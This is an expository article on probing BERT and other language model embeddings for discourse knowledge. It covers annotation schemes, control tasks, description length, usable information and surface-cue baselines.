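# Probing Language Model Embeddings for Discourse Knowledge Beyond Word and Grammar Cues

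## Embeddings, discourse and surface cues: the terms of the question

In linguistics, discourse means language beyond the single sentence: how sentences connect into a text, which people and things are under discussion, and what a speaker takes for granted or leaves the listener to infer. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from other words. It computes a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, for each word of a text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these vectors to find out which properties of the text they contain. Most of the early work concerned grammar within sentences, and Koto, Lau and Baldwin wrote in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (2021) that much less was known about discourse.

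Discourse knowledge is hard to probe for because single words often signal how parts of a text relate. A sentence containing "because" probably states a cause, and a classifier can learn this without any information about how the sentence's two halves are connected. A probe that predicts causes well may therefore be using discourse knowledge in the vectors or only detecting the word "because".

### From tokens to vectors

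A static embedding, the simpler kind of word vector, is the same for a given word in every context. Among the well-known methods for producing static embeddings, word2vec learns vectors by predicting a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, GloVe fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other, and fastText adds vectors for fragments of words. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, gives the example of "bear", whose unrelated noun and verb senses share one vector that lies somewhere between the two. A static embedding cannot hold anything about the particular text where the word appears.

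A contextual embedding represents a word with a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The models relevant here compute it with the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. At this stage the vector is the same wherever the token occurs. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the later steps would not otherwise account for word order.

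After that come the layers. Each has two steps, as Xiao and Zhu (2023), in *Introduction to Transformers*, set out. The first is self-attention, in which each token's vector takes in material from the vectors of other tokens. If h₁ to hₘ are the vectors that enter the layer, then for token i the layer computes a weighted sum:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₘhₘ

The weights add up to one, and αᵢⱼ is large when hᵢ and hⱼ have a large dot product, so the vectors determine how much each token contributes. In practice, the model first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices and computes several such sums in parallel. The layer adds cᵢ to hᵢ and rescales the result. In the second step, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds the network's output to the vector it received. The next layer takes the resulting vectors as input.

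Google researchers released BERT in 2018, and it has been the most often probed model since. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and its larger version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Each word in a text therefore has one contextual embedding per layer, and a probe may succeed at some layers and fail at others.

The weighted sum can include tokens from other sentences. For example, when a layer computes the vector for "him" in "Max fell. John pushed him.", the token "Max" is one of the terms in the sum. If its weight is 0.6, more than half of what the attention step adds to "him" comes from a word in the previous sentence. In the next layer, "pushed" can draw on this new vector for "him" and so indirectly pick up information about Max. The vector for one word can therefore hold information about other sentences,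 but whether it does depends on what the model had to learn.

BERT's main training task selects 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them behind a special mask, and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. In a second task, the model reads two stretches of text and has to tell whether the second follows the first in the source, as it does half of the time, or was picked at random from the corpus. BERT reached an accuracy of 97 to 98% on this second task. A model could solve most cases from shared vocabulary, without knowledge of discourse, because a random stretch of text will usually be about something else. RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture, dropped the task. Devlin and colleagues thought it critical to train BERT on whole documents rather than shuffled sentences, because only documents supply long unbroken passages.

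GPT and Llama learn by predicting the next token from the preceding ones. The task would be trivial if the model had access to later tokens, so the attention weights on them are zero. Models of this kind are called decoders, and models with two-sided attention, such as BERT, are called encoders. The difference affects what a probe can find in a given vector. In "Max fell. John pushed him.", an encoder's vector for "fell" can reflect the push, but a decoder's cannot, in any layer, because it is computed only from the tokens up to and including "fell". Anything a decoder has computed about the link between the two sentences has to be in the vectors of the second one.

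### Three kinds of discourse knowledge

The link between the falling and the pushing is a discourse relation, and information about such relations is the first kind of discourse knowledge. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) presents this example, which comes from the semanticists Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides, alongside its reversal, "John pushed Max. He fell." Readers of either version infer that the push came first and caused the fall, although the original mentions the fall first. Neither version has a connective, a word or phrase such as "because" or "however" that signals the relation, so the relation in both is implicit. A relation with a connective is explicit.

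Discourse knowledge also covers the entities under discussion. In "The house was big, the door two meters tall", another example from Zeldes and colleagues, the door gets a definite article at its first mention because readers can infer a door from the house. The two differ in what linguists call information status: the house is new to the text, while the door is inferable. If the next sentence began with "It", the pronoun would refer to something already mentioned, and a reader would have to decide whether that was the house or the door.

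The third kind concerns content that the speaker doesn't state outright. "Some of the guests have met his wife" takes for granted that he has a wife, which is a presupposition. It also suggests that not all of the guests have met her. This is an implicature, which the speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning and can take back without contradiction ("in fact, all of them have").

A model could have information of one kind and lack another, so evidence about relations, say, does not carry over to presupposition.

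### Where the labels come from

A probe needs examples that people have labelled for the property in question. For discourse relations, most of these examples come from two annotation schemes, which involve quite different tasks for the annotator.

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) began in about 1983, when a team at the University of Southern California wanted a computer to write coherent text and found no theory of discourse detailed enough to program from. The analyst divides a text into small units, roughly clauses, and links neighbouring units by relations such as evidence, concession or elaboration. The linked units form spans, which the analyst links in turn, until one tree covers the whole text. In most relations one span, the nucleus, matters more to the author's purpose than the other, the satellite. The RST site's *Introduction to RST* analyses the abstract of a magazine article,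 "Darwin as a Geologist". It treats the last sentence, about Darwin's significant contribution to the field, as evidence that he did work as a geologist, though no word in the abstract mentions evidence. The analyst chooses such a label by judging what the author plausibly intended, so two careful analysts can disagree, and one text can have more than one analysis.

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) records relations between pairs of text spans, called arguments, and leaves open whether these pairs form any larger structure, such as a tree. Prasad, Webber and Joshi (2014), in *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation*, explain that annotators find it hard to classify relations directly, so the scheme has them start from words. Where a connective was present, they marked its two arguments and its sense. If two adjacent sentences in a paragraph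 had no connective, they looked for one that would fit. For example, they inserted "as a result" between a sentence about the Environmental Protection Agency imposing a gradual ban on asbestos and one about almost all remaining uses being outlawed by 1997, and labelled the pair as an implicit causal relation. Some pairs accept no connective because the second sentence only adds information about someone mentioned in the first, and the scheme labels these as entity relations. In the first two sentences of the corpus, for example, Pierre Vinken is about to join a board, and then his other job is given.

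The second release of the Penn Discourse Treebank contains 18,459 explicit and 16,053 implicit relations (Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues, 2007, *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual*). It sorts their senses into four broad classes: temporal, contingency (which includes cause), comparison and expansion. The third release added about 13,000 annotations (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019, *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0*).

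RST labels let researchers study the structure of a whole document, for instance which of two spans is the nucleus. PDTB labels suit questions about a single link between two stretches of text. Both the PDTB and the first large RST corpus (385 documents) consist of *Wall Street Journal* articles, so much of the evidence on relations comes from American business news. The corpus of Zeldes and colleagues is an exception, covering 12 spoken and written genres. Researchers need other datasets to study coreference, presupposition and implicature.

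### Surface cues

A surface cue is a property of words or grammar that makes it possible to predict a discourse label without discourse knowledge. Lexical cues include which words occur, how common they are in the language, and how many words two sentences share. Syntactic cues include part of speech, tense and sentence construction.

*eRST* gives an example of contrast that, with a full stop in place of its comma, reads "Kim danced. Yun didn't dance." A classifier could label it correctly without comparing what Kim did with what Yun did. It could use a lexical rule that predicts contrast when the second sentence contains a negation and repeats a verb from the first, or a syntactic rule that predicts contrast when both sentences consist of a name followed by a verb phrase. The lexical rule misses the contrast in "Kim danced. Yun stayed in her chair.", which has no negation or repeated verb.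 The syntactic rule also predicts contrast for "Kim danced. Yun applauded.", although the applause is most naturally a response to the dance. Either rule could still score well on a collection of texts in which contrasts happen to come with negations or parallel sentences.

Other discourse labels have their own cues. A pronoun nearly always refers to something already mentioned, so part of speech alone predicts information status fairly well, and the word "his" often signals a presupposition that somebody has something. Li describes a similar, well-known shortcut in tests of language understanding, where models can learn to label two sentences contradictory whenever a negation word is present.

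Surface cues are legitimate evidence of discourse relations. *eRST* catalogues negation, repetition, tense and parallel syntax as signals that support an analyst's reading of these relations, and people surely use them too. But the cues make a probe's success harder to interpret. A contextual embedding starts as the token's own static vector, and every layer adds to the vector it receives, so traces of the word's identity probably survive into the higher layers. Those traces also carry information about the word's frequency and usual part of speech. A probe on embeddings can therefore use lexical cues, whatever else the vectors contain.

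The question is whether contextual embeddings carry information about discourse beyond these cues. A person could guess many of a passage's discourse labels from its surface cues alone, so a probe's score means little without a surface baseline, which is a predictor given only those cues. If the embeddings improve on the baseline for texts the probe has not seen, they contain information that the listed cues do not. If they bring no improvement, the probe's success gives no reason to credit the embeddings with discourse knowledge.

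Surface cues are not always easy to separate from discourse knowledge. In "Max fell. John pushed him.", the verbs alone suggest a cause, because pushing people tends to make them fall, so a table of verb pairs would be enough to predict the right label. Such a table counts as a surface cue, since it doesn't record who did what to whom. It would produce the same label for "John fell. He pushed Max.", where the push is no longer the obvious explanation of the fall. An embedding that distinguished these two texts correctly would be better evidence of discourse knowledge than one that only led to correct labels for texts like the first.

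Most of the early evidence comes from models of about BERT's size, released between 2018 and 2021. BERT has 110 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) in its smaller version and 340 million in its larger one, a small fraction of what large models have now. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles in the neighbouring field of syntax. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in those articles, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Encoders dominated at first, but decoders have taken over in later years.

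Probing requires access to a model's internal vectors, which the companies behind the strongest current models do not release. Most outside researchers can query these models but cannot train probes on them, so to study recent decoders they depend on models with published weights, such as Llama.

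## What it means for a probe to find something in an embedding

To run a probing experiment, a researcher needs a model's weights, texts that people have labelled, and a small classifier. Suppose the model is BERT, and each text is a pair of sentences labelled by whether the second gives the cause of the first. The researcher runs each text through BERT and saves the vectors from one layer, say the eighth. The researcher keeps BERT's weights frozen while training the classifier. Otherwise BERT could learn to recognise causes during the experiment, and a good score would not show what its vectors contained beforehand.

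Most labels apply to more than one token, so the researcher also has to combine, or pool, the tokens' vectors into one. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) represented a word by the vector of its first token, and a whole news article by the vector of a special token that the model adds to every input. Another option is to average the vectors. For causal relations, it makes sense to average each sentence's vectors separately and join the two averages end to end, because a single average would mix information about the two events.

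For a pooled vector h, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row for each label, so each label gets a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus a constant from b. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A probe with one hidden layer puts another step in between:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe detect patterns that no weighted sum can express, such as a label that depends on whether two of the numbers in h have the same sign. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on texts held back from training.

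### Edge probing

*What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) puts eight kinds of linguistic labelling into one format, called edge probing. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two marked spans, and a label. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the spans might be "Disney" and "it", and the label records that they refer to the same thing. The name comes from treating the label as a graph edge that links the spans.

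The probe gets only the vectors of the tokens inside the spans. It multiplies each vector by a learned matrix and takes a weighted average within each span, with weights it computes from the vectors. It joins the averages end to end and passes them to a small network with a hidden layer. Since the probe has no access to the words between "Disney" and "it", anything it uses from the rest of the sentence must have reached those two vectors through the language model's computation.

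Tenney and colleagues measured what context contributes by training the same probe on each model's static input vectors. Their metric was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the probe misses labels or assigns wrong ones. For the larger BERT, F1 on dependency labels, which give the grammatical link between two words, such as subject or object, rose from 80.2 with the static vectors to 95.4 with the contextual embeddings. On coreference, the task in the Disney example, it rose from 75.7 to 91.4.

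The format suits discourse relations because the two spans can be the two arguments of a relation. However, the original tasks all stay within a single sentence. The researchers also supply the correct spans, so a good score doesn't show whether the vectors would help anyone find them.

### From a good score to a claim about the vectors

A claim that a model encodes a property usually rests on an argument like this:

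1. The probe predicts the property in unseen texts better than a predictor that ignores the text.
2. The probe receives nothing about those texts except the model's vectors.
3. The probe has not simply learned the task from the training labels, with little help from the vectors.
4. No other property that the vectors carry, such as the presence of a telltale word, would produce the same score.
5. So the vectors encode the property.

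Comparing a probe's score with that of a predictor that ignores the text is easy, but it can change how good the score looks. In the coreference data used in *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022), always giving the more common answer is right 78% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% would mean very little. The experiment's design controls what the probe receives, but testing whether telltale words explain the score requires separate baselines. Even sound evidence that an embedding contains a property would not show that the model uses that property when it predicts text.

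The remaining issues are the premise about the probe's own learning, which was the first to receive sustained criticism, and the word "encode", which proved harder to define than it looks.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A part-of-speech probe could identify the word from each vector and then output the tag that word usually had in training. Its accuracy would be high, but the vectors would have supplied only the word's identity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) set out to measure how well a probe can memorise in this way.

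In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags, and keeps it wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as a preposition. No linguistic regularity connects words to these tags, so a probe has to memorise them one by one. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

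Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a contextual model slightly older than BERT that reads text word by word with recurrent networks instead of attention. Its vectors have 1,024 numbers and the tag set has 45 tags, so a linear probe has about 46,000 adjustable numbers. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million. On ELMo's first contextual layer, their accuracies in per cent were:

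| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Compared with ten hidden units, the large hidden layer gains a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than twenty points on the random ones, so most of its capacity is evidently unnecessary for part of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

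Low selectivity shows that a probe could have scored well by memorising, but the probe may still have found and used a real regularity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also questioned why memorising should count against a probe, since knowing a language requires memorising a great deal about individual words. They pointed out that random tags make an odd comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table.

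Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe itself could learn it. However, accuracy on the random tags also depends on which vectors the probe gets. Li and colleagues compared GPT-2, an early decoder with 117 million parameters, with a copy whose parameters were all reset to random values. A probe with a hidden layer learned the random tags with 69.6% accuracy from the real GPT-2 but only 45.7% from the copy. For a linear probe, the figures were 48.8% and 35.8%. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify a word from its vector.

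Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. A linear probe predicts part of speech slightly less accurately from ELMo's second contextual layer than from its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but with higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something other than the word. That is plausible, but the second layer could also have higher selectivity merely because word identity is harder to read from it, even if it represents part of speech no better than the first.

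Selectivity can also mislead when used to compare methods. Besides training classifiers, Li and colleagues tried learning a sequence of vectors to place before the input so that GPT-2 itself would output the label. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three on the real GPT-2. But it also learned least from the random copy, where it identified real parts of speech only 13.1% of the time, against 47.9% for the probe with a hidden layer, so by that test it was the least able to learn the task on its own. Selectivity is useful as a warning that a probe may be too large, but it does not measure accuracy corrected for what the probe learns by itself.

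The control method is harder to apply to discourse. A probe can learn a random tag for a word because the word appears again in the test set, but most pairs of sentences occur only once. If each pair got its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen pairs, and subtracting the control score would just subtract chance performance. Aduah and Meyer had this problem with news topics, because a topic belongs to a whole text. They compared their probes with ones trained on the vectors of an untrained network, which works equally well for discourse relations.

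### Description length

Accuracy ignores how much effort it took to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring both at once by treating the probe as a tool for compressing labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the embeddings but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, that label costs one bit. At a probability of 1/8 it costs three bits, and at a probability near 1 almost nothing. For n labels y₁ to yₙ and vectors x₁ to xₙ, the cost is

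L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, however, so the full cost has to include the probe as well. One way to include it is the online code. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a training procedure. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without any compression, and both of them train a probe on those. She uses it to compress the labels up to 0.2%, they train a new probe on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels, t₁ examples in the first block, and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

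L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | their vectors)

If the property is clear in the vectors, even a probe trained on little data will predict the next block well, and the total code length will stay low. If the probe has to memorise each word, it will need most of the data before it predicts well, and by then Alice will have used many bits to send the early blocks.

The variational code charges for the probe directly:

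L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

In this formula, α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution learned in training. The term KL(β‖α) measures in bits how far β is from α. The expectation E averages over weights drawn from β. Weights that need not be exact take few bits to encode, and training can prune units that contribute nothing.

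Voita and Titov repeated the comparison of real and random tags on ELMo. On its static bottom layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better, but the online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Pruning also left a smaller probe for the real tags. On the first contextual layer, both probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of these units, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

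Coreference, the one task in Voita and Titov's study that bears on discourse, gave a less consistent result. They compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained bottom layer but had random weights above it. On the first contextual layer, accuracy was 92.9% for the trained model and 90.7% for the random one, and the online code was shorter for the trained model (51 kilobits against 65). On the second layer, the online code was again shorter for the trained model, but the variational code was shorter for the random one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). In the other six tasks, both codes were shorter for the trained model on both layers. Description length is less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe, but for coreference the result still depends on the code.

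### The information-theoretic objection

All of this assumes that there is a difference between a probe that finds a property in the vectors and a probe that learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues argued that there is none. They started from mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If T is the label and R is the embedding, then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

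H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that computation cannot increase mutual information. BERT computes its embeddings from the sentence S and has no other source of information about it, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about discourse as the text does. They can take so many values that two different sentences will practically never receive the same ones, so the vectors determine the sentence. Someone with unlimited resources could recover "Max fell. John pushed him." from its embeddings, read it, and label the relation between its two sentences. The vectors of a randomly initialised network would hold the same information if it also gave every text its own vectors, so a researcher can't learn anything about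 training by asking whether the information is present.

The argument also reverses the usual advice to keep probes small. Any probe's predictions give a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the best probe they can train, even if it memorises.

What remains measurable, on this view, is how much context adds to the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText in eleven languages, training fifty probes of varying size for each estimate and keeping the best. The table gives two of the languages, with the remaining uncertainty about the label in bits:

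| Task and language | No vectors | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the total uncertainty. On dependency labels it did better in all eleven, but the largest gain was 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

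The percentages are higher when measured against the uncertainty that fastText leaves, which is all that context could remove. In English, BERT removes 55% of this uncertainty for dependency labels and about 40% for part of speech. The overall figures are low mostly because a word by itself reveals so much about its grammar. Many discourse labels depend on other sentences, so a static embedding should leave more uncertainty about those labels.

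BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, because they determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The probes for Turkish part of speech nevertheless did worse with BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attributed such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from a limited training set, and they called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

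### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had published such a definition a little earlier, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They illustrate the need for it with an encrypted message. In terms of mutual information, the message reveals everything about the plans it describes, because unlimited computation could decipher it, but it is useless to anyone without the key. Deciphering the message makes its information usable without increasing the mutual information.

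Their definition begins with a set V of predictors, for instance all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y given an input X is the lowest average cost that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label y after receiving x. Usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which the input lowers that cost:

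I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ stands for no input. The definition requires that predictors in V be able to ignore their input, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and BERT's vectors are again no better than the text. When V is limited, computation can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that learned features create no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

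The texts "John pushed Max. Max fell." and "Max fell. John pushed Max." contain the same words, but the cause comes first in one and second in the other. A linear classifier that receives only word counts gets identical input for both, so it cannot tell them apart. If a linear probe on BERT's embeddings can, then BERT's layers have turned word order into something that a weighted sum can detect. This would be a nontrivial finding about what the model has computed, even though the embedding contains the same information as the sentence.

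On this reply, "encodes" always means "encodes for predictors of a certain kind". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high mutual information with a property and still offer little usable information about it, if the encoding is highly nonlinear. Researchers have to choose the kind of predictor, V, and their choice can change whether the representation counts as encoding the property. There is some reason to prefer linear probes for transformers, because each layer starts by multiplying its input vectors by learned matrices, so the next layer can easily use linearly available information. But linear probes miss some information. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe with a hidden layer found 92.3% of the grammatical links between words, against 89.0% for a probe without one. *Understanding AI from the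 Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends simple probes wherever possible and extra checks when only a nonlinear probe succeeds.

Usable information is also defined by the best predictor in V, regardless of how many labelled examples it would take to find it. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from a sample. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of this estimate. The bound shrinks as the sample grows, typically in inverse proportion to the square root of its size, and is looser for richer sets of predictors. Description length includes the difficulty of learning in its score, so it is the more natural measure when labels are scarce, as they are for most discourse properties.

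### Reading a null result

When a probe fails, it shows only that one type of predictor, trained on a certain number of examples, did not recover the property from vectors taken from certain layers and tokens. Any of these choices can cause the failure. Barez and colleagues' list of inappropriate uses of probing includes concluding from low accuracy that a property is not encoded.

Too little training data can make a probe inaccurate even when the vectors are good. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400. Accuracy on part of speech held up well, but accuracy on grammatical links fell considerably, even though the vectors were the same. A discourse property that takes many examples to learn could therefore seem absent from the embeddings only because the probe was trained on a small corpus.

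A small test set can also hide a real difference between two embeddings. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to predict whether a sentence was in the past or present tense, from either BERT or averaged GloVe vectors. BERT was ahead by about three percentage points in their largest sample. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to give the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but 4,096 sentences were enough. A test set made from a tenth of the implicit relations in the second release of the Penn Discourse Treebank would have about 1,600 examples, few enough that a three-point advantage could easily go unnoticed.

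The researcher may also have picked the wrong layer. Tenney and colleagues gave their probe either BERT's top layer together with the static input vectors, or a mixture of all layers with learned weights. For the larger BERT, the mixture raised F1 from 80.1 to 87.0 on types of phrase and from 77.6 to 82.4 on semantic relations between nouns. They concluded that the most relevant information is in the middle layers. Aduah and Meyer found a similar pattern for part of speech, with selectivity rising through the middle layers and dipping slightly at the end. In both cases, probing only the top layer would underestimate the model.

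Even when the layer is right, the information may be at a different token. In "Max fell. John pushed him.", a probe that gets only the vector for "fell" cannot find what the model has stored at the final full stop. If the model is a decoder, the vector for "fell" depends only on the text up to that word, so a probe on it could only guess at the push. This is a rare case where a probe fails because the information is absent from the vector, and we know this from the architecture without running an experiment.

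A probe's failure to find a property can become more informative as other explanations are ruled out. A researcher can probe every layer, add a hidden layer to the probe, and check whether accuracy is still rising as the training set grows. The researcher can also run the same probe, with equally many examples, on a property known to be recoverable from the vectors. Suppose a probe recovers verb tense from 10,000 pairs of sentences but stays at chance on causal relations in the same pairs, at every layer, and does no better with 10,000 more. The most likely explanation is that the model has not put causal relations into a form that this kind of probe can use.

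## Ruling out word frequency, part of speech and other surface cues

A probe on BERT's embeddings might separate noun phrases that introduce something new from ones that refer to something already mentioned, with accuracy well above chance on unseen texts. The embeddings may encode this distinction, called information status, or the probe may be relying only on part of speech, since pronouns rarely introduce anything new. Checking whether the probe has memorised its training labels does not show which explanation is correct.

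### What "beyond surface cues" means

The researcher first has to write down the cues. Let C be the cues for one example, say the part of speech of a noun phrase's main word and that word's frequency in a large corpus. Let Y be the discourse label, R the embedding, and V the set of allowed predictors. The embeddings carry information about the label beyond C if

H_V(Y | C, R) < H_V(Y | C)

The best predictor in V that receives both the cues and the embedding has a lower average loss than the best one that receives only the cues. The gain over the surface baseline is the difference between the two losses, though researchers can also measure the gain in percentage points of accuracy.

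Comparing embeddings with a list of surface cues rules out only the cues on that list. Embeddings could predict better than part of speech and frequency just because they also encode whether a noun names a person, which is another property of the word. A gain over a short list is therefore weak evidence of discourse knowledge. The evidence gets stronger if the gain remains as the researcher adds cues.

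The choice of predictor family V also matters. In "Kim danced. Yun didn't dance.", only one sentence has a negation, which suggests a contrast, whereas a negation in both or neither does not. If a linear predictor receives one number per sentence for whether it has a negation, no weighted sum of the two can express "exactly one". But the model's layers may have already computed this combination, in which case a linear probe could detect it in the embeddings and beat the baseline, even though only negation words are involved. It is therefore safer to give the surface baseline a more flexible predictor, such as a network with a hidden layer, even when the probe is linear.

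### Why random labels are not enough

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word its own random label. Suppose a probe uses only part of speech from the vectors and labels 75% of noun phrases correctly. It would score little above 50% on the control task, because knowing that a word is a noun hardly helps predict its random label. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be close to 25 points, all of it due to part of speech. That is about the same selectivity as the linear part-of-speech probe on ELMo.

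High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe memorised words one by one, but the probe could still rely on a surface cue that sorts thousands of words into a few classes, which requires no memorising. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed recent models for inflection, meaning grammatical forms such as plural or past tense, and found selectivity of 40 to 60 points across models and languages. Accuracy still correlated strongly with frequency, and rare categories accounted for most of the errors. The high selectivity does not show whether the probes used frequency or did better on common categories because these supplied more training examples.

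A control task can test whether a probe relies on a surface cue if it leaves that cue intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only that early states succeed more often. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 with hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

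The same method could work for information status. The researcher would shuffle the labels "new" and "already mentioned" among noun phrases with the same part of speech and similar frequency. Most pronouns would still be labeled "already mentioned", so the control probe could still use those cues, and its score would serve as a surface baseline.

### The usual baselines

More often, researchers compare the probe with predictors that lack the information in question:

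| Baseline | What the predictor receives | What cannot fully explain the score if the probe does better |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Nothing about the text | Unequal numbers of each label |
| Most frequent label per word | The word, with its usual label in training | Memorised pairs of words and labels |
| Frequency alone | How common the word is in a large corpus | A rule such as "rare words introduce new things" |
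| Part of speech alone | The word's grammatical category | A rule such as "pronouns are already mentioned" |
| Static embeddings | One fixed vector per word | Anything that depends only on the word itself, including much of its meaning |
| Untrained transformer | Vectors from the same network with random weights | The surrounding words and their order, mixed without any training |

A probe should be compared with a baseline that uses all the surface cues together, not just with each cue alone. For example, part of speech alone might predict 78% of the labels and frequency alone 65%, while a predictor with both reaches 82%. A probe that scores 82% could then beat each single cue without having found anything else.

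Assigning each word its most frequent label is a strong baseline for grammar tasks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, applied this baseline to supertags, 1,327 labels that specify how a word combines with its neighbours, and it was right 71.6% of the time. For explicit discourse relations, the nearest equivalent is to assign each connective its most common relation. An implicit relation has no single word to look up, so the baseline has to use several words, such as the two main verbs.

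Static embeddings account for most of the cues that simpler baselines test, because a GloVe or fastText vector reflects a word's frequency and usual part of speech as well as its meaning. *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (2020) compared contextual embeddings with GloVe or fastText vectors, a fixed random vector for each word, and random guesses at predicting features of discourse structure. The random vectors identify each word but contain no information about its meaning or its similarity to other words. They still did much better than the best random-guessing method, so word identity alone predicts these features to some extent.

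GloVe vectors usually have 300 dimensions and come from a different training corpus, so comparing them with BERT's measures more than the effect of context. A closer comparison uses the same model's vector for the word without its sentence. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, used this check when probing Llama for word meanings.

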